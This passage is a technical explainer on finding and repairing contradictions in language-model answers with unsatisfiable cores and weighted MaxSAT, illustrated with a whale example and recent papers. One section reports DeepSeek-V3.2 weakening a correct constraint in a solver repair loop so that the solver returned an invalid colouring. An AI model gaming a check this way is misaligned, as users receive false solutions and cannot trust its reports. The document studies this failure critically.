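The minimal core is "fish" and "lungs", which conflict because a fish has gills and nothing has both gills and lungs. Testing the answers in a different order can give a different core. Going through the list backwards leaves "mammal" and "fish", and testing "mammal" and "lungs" first leaves "fish" and "not gills".

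These three pairs are the only minimal conflicts in the example. The other three answers can all be true together, so every conflict must include "fish", and "fish" contradicts each of them individually.

A minimal core can be larger than the smallest core. Suppose the model says that Ana is taller than Ben, Ben is taller than Cal, Cal is taller than Ana, and Ben is taller than Ana. If deletion starts with the last answer, the other three still contradict each other, so it discards that answer and ends with a core of three. But the first and last answers contradict each other, so they form a core of two. Finding a minimum core, one with the fewest possible members, takes a wider search. The 2014 paper on small cores describes a method by Lynce and Marques-Silva that gives each clause a switch and searches all the cores. The wider search is rarely worth the extra computation if the purpose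 is only to show someone a conflict, since every member of a minimal core is already necessary to it.

When a solver can't return unsatisfiable cores, Salla and colleagues fall back on what they call deletion-based minimization. They describe it as removing constraints until the rest are satisfiable. Taken literally, that would leave a consistent set of constraints rather than a core. The deletion procedure removes a constraint for good only if the remaining ones are still unsatisfiable together.

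### From conflicts to corrections

Finding one core is not enough to repair the answers. If the system has found only the conflict between "fish" and "lungs", it might withdraw "lungs", but the answers would still be unsatisfiable because "fish" also conflicts with "mammal" and with "not gills".

A correction set is a set of commitments whose removal makes the rest satisfiable. It must contain at least one member of every minimal conflict, since otherwise a whole conflict would remain. Any set that meets this condition is a correction set, because removing it leaves no minimal conflict, and every unsatisfiable set contains one, which deletion would find. A set that contains at least one member of each of several other sets is called a hitting set.

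For the whale, removing "fish" alone resolves all three conflicts. The only way to resolve them while keeping "fish" is to remove "mammal", "not gills" and "lungs". Both sets of removed answers are minimal correction sets, because restoring any answer in them would bring back a conflict. Choosing between correction sets is a separate problem, which usually involves their size and the model's confidence.

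Listing every minimal conflict before choosing a repair can be impractical, because their number can grow exponentially with the number of answers. Suppose a model's answers place ten people in a loop, each taller than the next, and the system has asked about each comparison in two wordings, such as "Ana is taller than Ben" and "Ben is shorter than Ana". Hard rules make the two wordings equivalent. Each minimal conflict contains one of the two answers for each of the ten comparisons, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 minimal conflicts among only 20 answers. With 20 people, there are more than a million among 40 answers. However, withdrawing both answers about any one comparison resolves all of these conflicts.

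Conflicts and corrections can therefore differ greatly in number, and some programs look for both. *Hypergraph Neural Networks Accelerate MUS Enumeration* (2026) describes the standard approach, in which the program picks an unexplored subset and checks whether it is satisfiable. If the subset is unsatisfiable, the program shrinks it to a minimal conflict. If it is satisfiable, the program adds members until no other can be added without making it unsatisfiable, and the members left out form a minimal correction set. For example, starting from "mammal", it can add "not gills" and "lungs", which leaves out "fish".

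### Checking after each answer

A system can check answers one by one as they arrive or wait until it has all of them. Checking one by one makes conflicts easier to locate. The earlier answers were satisfiable together before the new one arrived, so every minimal conflict includes the new one, and withdrawing it restores consistency. This is convenient for a chatbot because the user has already read the earlier answers.

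The disadvantage is that the outcome depends on the order of the questions. Suppose the model first answers that a whale is a fish. Nothing contradicts this yet, so the system accepts it. The model then answers that a whale is a mammal, has no gills and has lungs, and each of these answers conflicts with the first. A system that always withdraws the newest answer would withdraw the three true answers and keep the false one. If the system had waited for all four answers, it could have found that "fish" was in every conflict.

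Salla and colleagues check after each answer, but their repair step can also withdraw earlier answers that appear in the core. Checking takes about one solver call per question, and repair adds about 0.3 on average. Averaged over five models, 52% of question sets ended up satisfiable without a solver, 88% when the model retried an answer that had caused a conflict, and 91% when it also received the core. Most of the gain therefore came from detecting conflicts, and locating them added a little more.

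### When the rule is wrong

A core identifies answers that cannot all be true under the rules, but not which of them is false. When several conflicts share an answer, as with "fish", that answer is reasonable to suspect, though it may be true. Suppose a model correctly answers that a lungfish is a fish, has gills and has lungs. Under the whale rules, these answers produce two minimal conflicts, "gills" with "lungs" and "fish" with "lungs". The smallest repair is to withdraw "lungs", which is in both conflicts, even though all three answers are true. The error is in the rule that nothing has both gills and lungs.

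That rule cannot appear in the core if only the answers have switches. If the rules have switches too, the first conflict becomes "gills", "lungs" and the rule against having both, and a person reading the list may notice the mistake. Extraction errors are harder to notice this way, because finding them requires comparing the extracted answer with the model's original one.

Sarkar (2026), in *From Errors to Proofs*, used cores to look for mistakes in the encoding. A language model translated whole puzzles, such as staff rosters or seating plans, into Answer Set Programming, a language for stating possible choices and the constraints that rule some of them out. If a solver then finds no solution, either the puzzle has none or the model wrote a constraint incorrectly, and the result alone doesn't show which.

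Sarkar's system runs the deletion procedure on the model's own constraints and shows the model the resulting minimal core. The system then prompts the model to correct any constraint that misstates the puzzle, or to leave the program unchanged if the puzzle really has no solution. The model can revise the program up to three times. The system never consults the correct answer.

One puzzle was a roster for six workers over five days. The core contained seven constraints: the staffing requirement for the last day and the limit on how much each worker could work. The model found that it had made the last day's requirement stricter than the text did, relaxed it, and got a valid roster on the next attempt.

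To measure the effect, Sarkar compared this with a version that returned only the solver's message that it had found no solution. The benchmark had 77 puzzles of seven kinds, 14 of them without a solution. Sarkar counted how often each system nevertheless presented a solution to one of those 14:

| Model | Asked directly, no solver | Solver with bare message | Solver with minimal core |
|---|---|---|---|
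| Gemma 4 31B | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 11 | 1 |

One of the 14 puzzles is to colour four points with three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. Every point is linked to every other, so four colours are needed. When DeepSeek-V3.2 received only the bare message, it weakened its correct colouring constraint until the solver found a colouring in which two linked points had the same colour. When it received the core, it classed the constraint as faithful to the text and left it unchanged, and the system correctly reported that there was no solution.

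Sarkar attributes the difference to the core, but only the version with the core also gives the model permission to leave the program unchanged. In the colouring puzzle, the core was the program's single colouring constraint, so naming it gave the model little new information, and the permission may have mattered more. A third version with the permission but no core would show whether it did.

The benefit was also limited to one model. Gemma 4 solved 89.6% of the puzzles when given the minimal core and 88.3% when given the bare message, a difference of one puzzle. It solved 84.4% without any repair, and 98.7% by reasoning step by step without a solver. Almost all of its failures with the solver were on staff scheduling, where the constraints require counting. It got none of those puzzles right at first and a third of them after repair with cores. A core can direct the model to the constraints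 that clash, but the model must still be able to write them correctly. If the model leaves a constraint out, the program may have a solution that breaks the puzzle's rules, and then the solver has no core to return.

DeepSeek-V3.2 has a zero in the first column because it never invented a solution when asked directly. The repair loop with the bare message therefore introduced the problem, and adding the core mostly removed it. Telling a model to try again until the solver finds no conflict gives it an incentive to delete whatever causes the conflict.

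### When nobody has written the rules

The method described so far for finding cores needs rules in logical form, which nobody has written for a collection of news reports or witness statements. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026) therefore replace the solver with a language model in *Foundations of Global Consistency Checking with Noisy LLM Oracles*, later revised as *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*. They give the model a list of claims and ask whether the claims are consistent. The model can use general knowledge, such as the fact that fish have gills, so the method needs neither rules nor extracted literals. However, the model can wrongly report a conflict or miss a real one.

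Their algorithm, QXR, takes a set of claims and one or more groups of claims that should be consistent. It works in rounds:

1. Ask the model whether each group is consistent, and stop if all of them are.
2. Find one minimal conflict in each inconsistent group.
3. Choose claims that hit all the conflicts found in this round, starting with the claim that appears in the most conflicts.
4. Remove the chosen claims and begin the next round.

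The third step may not find the smallest hitting set, because doing so is NP-hard. With m conflicts, it removes at most 1 + ln m times as many claims as the smallest set contains. For ten conflicts, that limit is about 3.3 times as many.

Deletion would take a lot of computation in the second step, since each test is a call to a language model. QXR instead uses QuickXplain, an algorithm Ulrich Junker published in 2004 that discards claims in large blocks. It splits the list in half, treats the second half as background, and searches the first half for claims that are necessary for the conflict. If the background is inconsistent by itself, the algorithm discards the whole first half, because the conflict doesn't depend on it. Otherwise it splits the first half again. After finishing with the first half, it searches the second half, using only the claims it has found so far as background.

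On the whale answers, QuickXplain sets "not gills" and "lungs" aside and searches "mammal" and "fish". It keeps "fish" and discards "mammal", because "fish" already contradicts the background. It then searches the other half with "fish" as the new background and keeps only "lungs", which gives the same core that deletion found. On longer lists, QuickXplain needs fewer calls than deletion. The number of calls grows in proportion to k log N for a conflict of k claims among N, so finding a contradictory pair among a thousand claims takes dozens of calls, while deletion takes a thousand.

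He and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the number of calls. Suppose there is exactly one conflict, its size k is known, and the model's verdicts are always correct. The conflict could be any of "N choose k" sets of claims. Each call has two possible results, so q calls can distinguish at most 2 to the power q cases. The method therefore needs at least log₂(N choose k) calls in the worst case, rounded up. For a conflicting pair among 30 claims, there are 435 possibilities, so the minimum is nine calls, whereas checking every pair would take 435. For a conflict of three claims, the minimum is twelve.

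### How well QXR works

For their main test, He and colleagues used claims from VitaminC, a fact-checking dataset. Each problem had 30 claims. Of these, 24 to 28 were compatible with each other, and each of the rest contradicted one of the compatible claims. They compared QXR with asking the same model directly for the largest consistent subset. Recall is the share of the compatible claims that a method kept, and precision is the share of the kept claims that came from the compatible group.

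| Model | Direct: precision | Direct: recall | QXR: precision | QXR: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 0.979 | 0.854 | 0.956 | 0.975 |
| Claude 4 | 0.956 | 0.877 | 0.938 | 0.983 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.980 | 0.730 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.984 | 0.926 | 0.956 | 0.995 |
| Mistral Large | 0.955 | 0.603 | 0.968 | 0.978 |

When asked directly, the models discarded many good claims. QXR kept nearly all of them, but its precision was slightly lower for four of the five models, meaning more of the inserted contradictions remained.

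The direct method is a weak baseline, though. With four inserted claims among the 30, a method that kept every claim would have a recall of 1, a precision of 26/30, or 0.87, and an F1 score, which combines the two, of about 0.93. Four of the five models scored lower when asked directly, between 0.74 and 0.92. QXR scored between 0.96 and 0.98, so it improved on keeping every claim, but by much less than the comparison with the direct method suggests.

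Every conflict in these problems was a pair, so the test doesn't show how QXR handles the larger conflicts that motivate it. The January version of the paper also reports results on artificial problems that include conflicts of three claims, such as A happening before B, B before C, and C before A. On these problems, QXR had a recall of 0.878 and a precision of 0.664, which means about a third of the claims it kept should have been removed. The direct method did worse overall, with a recall of 0.993 and a precision of 0.515.

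Consistency alone also can't explain the scores on VitaminC. When two claims contradict each other, removing either restores consistency, but only removing the inserted claim earns credit. The step that looks for a claim shared by several conflicts couldn't help, because the experiments put all the claims in one group and so found only one conflict per round. QXR's scores suggest that it still removed the inserted claim most of the time, presumably because the model's knowledge of the facts or the order of the claims influenced the result. If QXR had worked through the whale answers one conflict at a time, it could have removed "lungs", then "not gills", then "mammal", and kept "fish".

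### What is lost without a solver

If a solver finds a pair of commitments unsatisfiable, it will also find every larger set containing that pair unsatisfiable. Deletion and QuickXplain both rely on this property. A language model, however, might correctly judge two claims contradictory and then miss the same contradiction in a list of thirty. One such mistake can make QuickXplain discard the half of the list that contains the conflict, and the "minimal conflict" it returns may then be consistent.

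Because the search makes many calls, even a fairly accurate judge will often make at least one mistake. If each verdict is correct with probability 0.95 and errors are independent, a search of 20 calls has about a 36% chance of having no errors. The system could repeat each question and take the majority verdict, but this helps only if the errors are independent. He and colleagues acknowledge that a model's errors may be systematic, in which case it would give the same wrong verdict each time. Their experiments used a single call per question.

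The model's errors can also affect when QXR stops, because it stops once the model judges the remaining claims consistent. In the experiments, the model judged all the remaining claims at once, and He and colleagues consider a model's verdicts least reliable on long lists. QXR's final set is certain to be consistent if the model's judgments are correct, but when the model can err, He and colleagues can prove only that the set contains none of the conflicts that the search found.

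## Computing the smallest set of answers to retract

The four answers about the whale have two minimal correction sets. One contains only "fish", and the other contains the remaining three answers. To choose between them, MaxSAT assigns each answer a weight and finds the correction set with the lowest total weight.

### Rules as hard clauses, answers as soft ones

The rules become hard clauses. Each commitment becomes a soft unit clause, which is a clause with a single literal, and its weight is the cost of breaking it. The solver looks for an assignment of true and false to the atoms that satisfies every hard clause and minimizes

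cost = w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

Here wᵢ is the weight of commitment i, and bᵢ is 1 if the assignment makes that commitment false and 0 if it doesn't. The system retracts the commitments for which bᵢ is 1. Some systems, such as Jung and colleagues', instead maximize the weight of the satisfied clauses. This gives the same result, because the satisfied and broken weights always add up to the same total.

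Of the 16 possible assignments to mammal, fish, gills and lungs, only five satisfy the four rules. If each answer's weight is the model's confidence in it, their costs are:

| Atoms set to true | Answers broken | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| mammal, lungs | fish | 0.6 |
| lungs | mammal, fish | 1.5 |
| none | mammal, fish, lungs | 2.3 |
| fish, gills | mammal, not gills, lungs | 2.4 |
| gills | all four | 3.0 |

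The repair with the lowest total weight retracts "fish" and keeps three true answers. Retracting "mammal", "not gills" and "lungs" is also a minimal correction set, but its total weight is four times as high. A minimum correction set has the fewest possible answers or, when the answers have weights, the lowest possible total weight. If all weights are positive, a minimum set is always minimal, since restoring an unnecessarily retracted answer would lower the total weight. But a minimal set can be far from the minimum. It can even have a higher total weight than a set with unnecessary retractions, as the rows with totals of 2.3 and 2.4 show.

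### Choosing the weights

In many uses of MaxSAT, the weights depend only on preference. In *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability*, Orvalho, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2026) have a language model write code that turns a request into a MaxSAT problem that includes the user's preferences. For repairing answers, the weights should reflect how likely each answer is to be true, but the model's confidence is a poor weight even when it is accurate.

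Suppose a model answers only three questions about whales. It says that a whale is a mammal (confidence 0.99), that it is a fish (0.7) and that it has gills (0.7). A mammal has lungs and therefore no gills, so "mammal" conflicts with each of the other answers, while "fish" and "gills" are compatible. The system can retract either "mammal" or both of the others. Which is cheaper depends on the weights:

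| Weight of an answer | Cost of retracting "mammal" | Cost of retracting "fish" and "gills" | Cheaper repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | retract "mammal" |
| confidence p | 0.99 | 1.40 | retract "mammal" |
| log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)) | 4.60 | 1.69 | retract "fish" and "gills" |

"Mammal" is the only true answer of the three. Retracting the fewest answers and retracting the set with the lowest total confidence both discard it, which leaves a consistent description of a whale as a fish with gills. Suspecting the answer that occurs in the most conflicts also fails here, although it worked for the original four answers.

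Adding up confidences does little better than counting answers because a model that chooses between yes and no has a confidence of at least 0.5 in its choice. Any two answers therefore have a total confidence of at least 1, which is the most a single answer can have.

Weighting each answer by its log-odds avoids this. An answer with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), and its weight is the natural logarithm of those odds. The odds are 99 to 1 for "mammal" and 7 to 3 for "fish", so it would take six answers with a confidence of 0.7 to outweigh "mammal".

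The formula follows from looking for the most probable set of errors. Treat each confidence as the probability that the answer is true, and assume that errors are independent, which they often are not. The probability that certain answers are wrong and all the others right is then the product of p for every right answer and 1 − p for every wrong one. It can also be written as

(product of p over all answers) × (product of (1 − p)/p over the wrong answers)

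The first factor is the same whichever answers are wrong, so only the second matters. Its logarithm is the sum of −ln(p/(1 − p)) over the wrong answers, so the most probable set of errors is the one with the smallest sum of log-odds. The rules exclude some sets of errors as impossible, but they don't change how the remaining sets rank in probability.

For the whale, the probability that only "mammal" is right is 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0891, and the probability that only "mammal" is wrong is 0.01 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.0049. So the repair that keeps "mammal" is about 18 times as probable as the one that retracts it.

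Mitchell and colleagues use these weights in ConCoRD. They multiply a set's score by p/(1 − p) for each candidate answer it accepts, so the logarithm of the score is a sum of log-odds. In BeliefBank, Kassner and colleagues instead use confidences, multiplied by a constant chosen on separate data. The constant changes how much the answers count relative to soft rules, but not how answers compare with each other, since 0.99 is still less than 1.40 after both are multiplied by the same constant.

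REFLEX also uses the confidence itself as the penalty for retracting an answer, after rescaling it because the raw scores lie too close to 0 or 1. Kassner and colleagues interpret a penalty of c as making an assignment e^c times less probable. With penalties between 0 and 1, a single answer can change the probability by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, so even an answer that the model is nearly sure of is treated as at most 73% likely.

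Log-odds weights are reliable only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right. The solver keeps "mammal" only if its odds exceed the product of the odds of the other two answers, (7/3)² or about 5.4 to 1, which corresponds to a probability of 0.84. If the model's answers at a confidence of 0.99 are right only 80% of the time, the correct weight for "mammal" is 1.39, and the solver should retract it. BeliefBank's model was right about only 54% of the statements it accepted, so one would first have to measure how often its answers at each confidence level are true, and compute the weights from those frequencies.

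An answer with probability 0.5 has a weight of 0, so the solver can retract it without penalty. If the probability is below 0.5, the weight is negative, and the system should record the opposite literal with the weight's absolute value. A probability of 1 gives an infinite weight, which would turn the model's answer into a hard clause, so the system should cap probabilities at a value such as 0.999.

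The definition in *Learning to Solve Weighted Maximum Satisfiability with a Co-Training Architecture* (2025) also requires weights to be positive integers. Multiplying the log-odds by 1,000 and rounding gives 4,595 for "mammal" and 847 for each of the others. The same paper notes that a clause with a sufficiently large weight can replace a hard clause. Here a weight of 6,290 is enough. It is one more than the three answers' combined weight, so breaking a rule would carry a larger penalty than retracting all three answers.

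### Ties and near-ties

If the answers about Ana, Ben and Cal have equal weights, retracting any one of them is an equally good repair, and the solver's choice depends on details such as its search order. Suppose each answer independently had a 0.8 probability of being true. All three would be true with probability 0.512, but the rule excludes that case, so each answer's probability falls to (0.8 − 0.512)/(1 − 0.512), or about 0.59. The retracted answer has this probability too, so the solver retracts an answer that is more likely to be true than false.

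A more cautious system keeps only the answers that every optimal repair keeps. These answers are always consistent because they are part of a consistent set. In the height example, the system would retract all three answers, since each optimal repair drops a different one. If the model's output had also included the answer that Cal is taller than Dan, the system would keep it because it isn't part of any conflict. Retracting three answers when retracting one would restore consistency is reasonable if a false answer does more harm than a missing one.

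To check whether every optimal repair keeps an answer, the system can add the opposite literal as a hard clause and solve the problem again. If the minimum total weight of retracted answers rises, every optimal repair keeps the answer; otherwise, at least one drops it. With the original four whale answers weighted by confidence, forcing "not mammal" raises the minimum from 0.6 to 1.5, so every optimal repair keeps "mammal".

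*Pairwise Logical Selection of Enthymeme Completions under Semantic-Link Uncertainty* (2026) uses a similar comparison for arguments with an unstated premise. One example starts with an unlocked door and tests whether different missing steps, such as Maya entering the office and staying there, support the conclusion that she is in the office. The method solves a MaxSAT problem twice, first unchanged and then with a target literal forced. For each solution, it measures the weight of the broken links between statements.

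Exact ties are rare when weights come from a model's probabilities, but choosing between nearly tied repairs is almost as arbitrary. If two of the three height answers have a confidence of 0.80 and the third has 0.79, the solver will always retract the third, although that repair is only 1.06 times as probable as each alternative. A system could treat all repairs within some margin of the minimum as tied and keep only the answers that all of them keep.

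This requires a list of the best repairs. PySAT can produce one with its MaxSAT solver, RC2, which returns solutions in order of the total weight of the soft clauses they violate, lowest first. In an example from its documentation, each of three atoms has a soft clause of weight 1 that is satisfied when the atom is true, and hard clauses allow at most one atom to be true. RC2 first returns the three solutions with one true atom, which each violate soft clauses with a total weight of 2, and then the solution with no true atoms, where the total is 3. *Extending CDCL-based Model Enumeration with Weights* (2026) treats the same task with weights that are multiplied instead of added, and notes that taking logarithms turns the products into sums.

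Listing assignments can produce duplicates, because assignments that differ only on an atom without a commitment imply the same retractions. None of the three whale answers is about lungs, so a whale with lungs but none of the other three properties contradicts the same three answers as a whale with none of the four. PySAT has an option to list each minimal correction set only once.

### How hard the problem is

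A minimal correction set is fairly easy to find by adding the answers one by one and leaving out any that cause a conflict. This takes one solver call per answer, and each call is fast if every rule has at most two literals, as in the whale example.

Finding a minimum correction set is NP-hard even with two-literal rules. Suppose a model has answered yes to many questions, and the only rules are that certain pairs of these answers cannot both be true. Setting every atom to false easily satisfies the rules, but the smallest repair must retract at least one answer from every excluded pair and as few answers as possible. If the answers are the vertices of a graph and the excluded pairs are its edges, this is the minimum vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard. Any graph can arise in this way, so a fast method for all such repairs would also solve minimum vertex cover quickly.

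This matters little for short lists. The lists in the benchmark of Salla and colleagues average five answers, and five answers have only 32 subsets, so a program can check them all. Longer lists need a better search. Any known method can take too long in the worst case, but actual sets of answers usually have far more structure than that. Kassner and colleagues, for example, solved REFLEX's large belief graphs exactly. The cautious option multiplies the computation, since it may require another optimization for every answer that the first repair keeps.

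### How an exact solver works

RC2 is the solver that both ConCoRD and REFLEX use. The paper that introduced it, *RC2*, describes it as core-guided, meaning that it solves MaxSAT through a series of calls to an ordinary satisfiability solver and learns from the unsatisfiable core of each failed call. It won both categories, weighted and unweighted, in the main track of the 2018 MaxSAT Evaluation, a competition between solvers. In outline, it works as follows:

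1. Switch on all the answers and check them against the rules.
2. If the result is satisfiable, stop. The assignment is an optimal repair.
3. Otherwise, get a core. At least one of its members must go, so add the smallest weight in the core to a running cost.
4. Subtract that amount from the weight of every member, and switch off any member whose weight reaches zero.
5. Add a soft constraint, with that same amount as its weight, that at most one member of the core is false. Then check again.

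The solver needs the constraint in the last step because the running total counts only one broken member. A repair that breaks two must add to the total again. If the constraint itself appears in a later core, the solver loosens it to allow two broken members, and so on.

With log-odds weights, the three whale answers take three solver calls. The first call might return the core "mammal" and "fish". The smaller of their weights, 0.85, is added to the running total and subtracted from both, which leaves "mammal" with 3.75 and switches "fish" off. The second call finds the core "mammal" and "gills", which raises the total to 1.69, leaves "mammal" with 2.90 and switches "gills" off. The third call succeeds with "mammal" true and the other two false, so exactly one answer from each core is retracted. The running total never exceeds the weight of the best repair, and this repair's weight equals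 the total, so no repair has a lower weight.

Each core makes the problem larger, because the solver has to add clauses to express "at most one of these". Many large cores can bloat the problem and make each solver call harder (Berg and Jarvisalo, 2017). RC2 tries to shrink each core with the deletion procedure before using it but, according to PySAT's documentation, abandons any test call that reaches 1,000 conflicts. A variant for problems with very unequal weights divides the soft clauses into levels and activates them in stages.

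### A decoder that proves its repairs

A user can check that the remaining answers are consistent from the assignment the solver returns. Checking that no smaller repair exists is harder, because it requires ruling out every assignment that would retract fewer answers.

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) lists several solver errors, including one in which Z3, the solver used in BeliefBank, wrongly called a small arithmetic problem unsatisfiable. The problem asks for a whole number between −4 and 4 that doesn't become 0 when divided by 5 and then by 2. The number −1 works, because the standard that Z3 follows rounds both −1/5 and −1/2 down to −1. The listed errors involve arithmetic, sets and similar extensions, so they are more worrying when repairing meeting schedules than when repairing plain clauses.

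*Certified Coherent Reasoning for LLMs via Weighted MaxSAT and Belief-Revision Geometry*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine learning conference ICLR, proposes that a system should deliver a proof with every repair. According to the abstract, the language model supplies candidate answers with preference scores, and a "decoder" translates the choice between them into MaxSAT. The decoder returns a consistent set of answers with a certificate that the set satisfies the rules and, optionally, a certificate that it is optimal. The abstract reports no experiments and doesn't spell out the definitions, so the calculations below apply its short descriptions to the whale example.

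A person can check an optimality certificate for the three whale answers by hand. Any repair must resolve two conflicts, "mammal" with "fish" and "mammal" with "gills". Retracting "mammal" resolves both, but it has a weight of 4.60. A repair that keeps "mammal" must retract the other two answers, which have a combined weight of 1.69. Every repair either keeps or retracts "mammal", so 1.69 is the minimum. For hundreds of clauses, the certificate would be a long list of logical steps that a small, separate program could check.

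The abstract also proposes two measures of how inconsistent a model's answers are. One, the coherence gap, is the log-preference that the system gives up to make the answers consistent. If the preferences are log-probabilities, the model's three whale answers score ln(0.99 × 0.7 × 0.7) = −0.72 and the repaired ones score ln(0.0891) = −2.42. The gap is 1.69, which equals the summed log-odds of the two retracted answers. For the original four answers, the gap is 0.41, because the system retracts only one answer, which had a confidence of 0.6.

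Repair distance, an idea from belief revision theory, is the smallest number of changes that makes the answers consistent. It is 1 for the three whale answers, because retracting "mammal" is enough, whereas the repair with the smallest coherence gap makes two changes. The two measures can therefore lead to different repairs, and here the repair with fewer changes discards the true answer.

The number of broken clauses does not determine the repair distance. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) contains an assignment to eight atoms that breaks two of 16 clauses, but the nearest satisfying assignment differs from it in three atoms. Two atoms, x₄ and x₈, occur in both broken clauses. Changing either one alone would satisfy both clauses but break at least one other.

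The abstract also mentions a probabilistic version, a "KL projection onto the coherent support set". Instead of choosing one repair, this sets the probability of every inconsistent combination of answers to zero and scales up the rest in proportion. The rules allow four combinations of the three whale answers, with a total probability of 0.097:

| True answers | Probability before | Probability after |
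|---|---|---|
| mammal | 0.0891 | 91.9% |
| fish and gills | 0.0049 | 5.1% |
| gills | 0.0021 | 2.2% |
| none | 0.0009 | 0.9% |

The probability of "mammal" falls from 99% to 92%, that of "fish" from 70% to 5%, and that of "gills" from 70% to 7%. These updated probabilities are more informative than a list of retractions and would reveal a near-tie. However, computing them requires adding up the probabilities of all the consistent combinations, whose number can grow exponentially, whereas MaxSAT only has to find the best one.

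### Accepting answers one at a time

The simplest alternative to MaxSAT is to go through the answers in turn, accepting each one that is consistent with those already accepted and recording "unknown" for the rest. Salla and colleagues test this as a version of their system without repair. The retracted answers form a minimal correction set, meaning that adding any of them back would cause a contradiction, but there may be a different set with fewer answers whose retraction would also restore consistency.

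The order of the answers then replaces the weights. Going from the most to the least confident answer works for both sets of whale answers. It accepts "mammal" first and later rejects "fish", as well as "gills" where the model claimed them. This method fails when several moderately confident answers should outweigh one that is slightly more confident. Suppose a model says with 0.8 confidence that a trout is a mammal, and with 0.75 confidence each that it is a fish and that it has gills. The method accepts "mammal" and rejects the two true answers, whose log-odds total 2.20. MaxSAT would instead retract "mammal", whose log-odds are 1.39.

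When a new answer in a conversation conflicts with earlier ones, Salla and colleagues' full system looks for a repair that retracts as few earlier commitments as possible. It breaks ties by preferring a repair that leaves the new label unchanged, and then one with a simpler commitment. The system ignores the model's confidence, so it can change a nearly certain new answer to preserve doubtful earlier ones. *LogicVault*, another workshop paper, also checks each new answer against the stored ones, and returns a minimal core to the model when they conflict.

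In Salla and colleagues' results, protecting earlier answers from retraction seems to have reduced consistency only slightly. Allowing the repair to retract them raised the share of consistent question sets from 89% to 91%. The version without repair reached just 84%, which is more puzzling. If the case file is consistent and every conflicting answer becomes "unknown", which adds no commitment, the final set should always be satisfiable. The paper doesn't explain why 16% of the sets were inconsistent. Its implementation or scoring probably differs from the description.

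A system can also combine the two approaches by checking each answer as it arrives and running MaxSAT over all the answers only when it finds a conflict. PySAT's version of RC2 accepts new clauses between runs, so the system wouldn't have to rebuild the problem each time. Answers the user has already read can get extra weight to reflect the drawback of retracting them, though a large enough difference in log-odds could still outweigh it.

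## What to do with a retracted answer

Retracting "fish" makes the whale answers consistent, but a user who asked whether a whale is a fish still needs a reply. The system can return "unknown", flip the answer to "no", replace it with a weaker statement, ask the model again, or keep the answer and drop a rule. The remaining answers usually imply an answer to the question, which narrows the choice.

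### Why the remaining answers settle the question

Suppose the rules are hard and the solver has found a minimal correction set. Let H be the rules, K the answers the system keeps, and c any one of the answers it retracts. If H, K and c were satisfiable together, the system could have kept c and retracted only the others. Those others would then form a smaller correction set contained in the first, so the first would not be minimal. Therefore every assignment that satisfies H and K makes c false, which means the rules and the kept answers entail "not c".

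For the whale, each remaining answer is enough by itself, since "fish" conflicts with all three.

Replying "unknown" is consistent, since it adds no commitment, but it doesn't answer a question that the other answers have already decided. To leave the question open, the system's remaining answers must be compatible with both "fish" and "not fish". For the whale, that means giving up "mammal", "not gills" and "lungs" as well. The smallest repair gives up a total confidence of 0.6, and a neutral one gives up 3.0. Staying neutral requires giving up less in the height example. After the system retracts CA, AB and BC still entail "not CA", but retracting either of them as well reopens the question.

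The cautious repair keeps only the answers that every optimal repair keeps. When optimal repairs disagree about an answer, one keeps it and another entails its negation. The cautious repair is a subset of both, so it is neutral about that answer, meaning it is consistent with either the answer or its negation. It isn't neutral about "fish", because the answers about the whale have only one optimal repair.

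The system could also achieve neutrality by weakening the answers, replacing "mammal" with "fish or mammal", "not gills" with "fish or not gills", and "lungs" with "fish or lungs". These clauses still allow a whale to be a fish, and if someone later establishes that it isn't, all three original answers return. *SATEN*, a program by Williams and Sims for revising beliefs, includes this option. When a new belief a conflicts with an old belief b, the program can store "b or a" instead of deleting b.

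The proof fails if the correction set isn't minimal. If a system retracted both "mammal" and "fish", its remaining answers would rule out "fish" but not "mammal". The system can check for this by adding each retracted answer back in turn. If the answers are still satisfiable together, the restored answer can stay, and otherwise its negation follows from the others.

### When to flip

The flipped answer is certain to be true only if the rules and the remaining answers are true. If the four whale confidences are independent probabilities, the assignments that satisfy the rules have a total probability of 0.2356. Only one of them makes a whale a fish, and its probability is 0.0036. "Not fish" therefore has a probability of about 98.5%, and "no" is a good reply. In the height example with three equally likely answers, the retracted answer was still about 59% likely to be true. Flipping it would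 probably produce a false answer, so "unknown" is a better reply. If a false answer does three times as much harm as a true one does good, the system should flip only when the negation is more than 75% likely to be true.

Systems that read their final answers from the solver's assignment, as BeliefBank and REFLEX do, flip a retracted answer by default. But an assignment gives every atom a value, even an atom that could be either true or false. If the model's only answer were that a whale is not a fish, the solver would still return a value for whether a whale has lungs, and reporting it would be a guess. The system should report a value only if adding the opposite literal makes the set unsatisfiable.

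Flips are less informative when a question has many possible answers. Knowing that Tbilisi is not the capital of Afghanistan doesn't identify the capital. ConCoRD could switch to Kabul only because Kabul was on the model's list of likely answers. If two candidates remain, the system can report both, as in "the meeting is on Monday or Tuesday". This is more useful than "unknown".

Flipping a retracted answer does the most harm when a rule is wrong. For the lungfish, the smallest repair withdraws the true answer "lungs". Replying "unknown" would only lose that answer, whereas a flip would tell the user that a lungfish has no lungs. Dropping the rule against having both gills and lungs, for lungfish only, would keep all three true answers. One conflict isn't enough to tell whether the rule or an answer is wrong, but a rule that appears in cores for many different animals is suspect. In a case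 file, the rules are true by definition, so the system shouldn't drop any.

Asking the model the same question again is of limited use, because once the system has decided to keep the other whale answers, it has to reject a second "yes" just as it rejected the first. A new question, such as whether whales suckle their young, could provide evidence that the solver didn't have. Salla and colleagues describe an optional variant that samples several answers, discards those that conflict with earlier commitments, and takes a vote among the rest. If the system had already committed to "mammal" and 15 of 20 samples were "fish", the vote would count only the other five. The earlier answer would override any number of conflicting samples, even if it was wrong.

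### What belief revision theory adds

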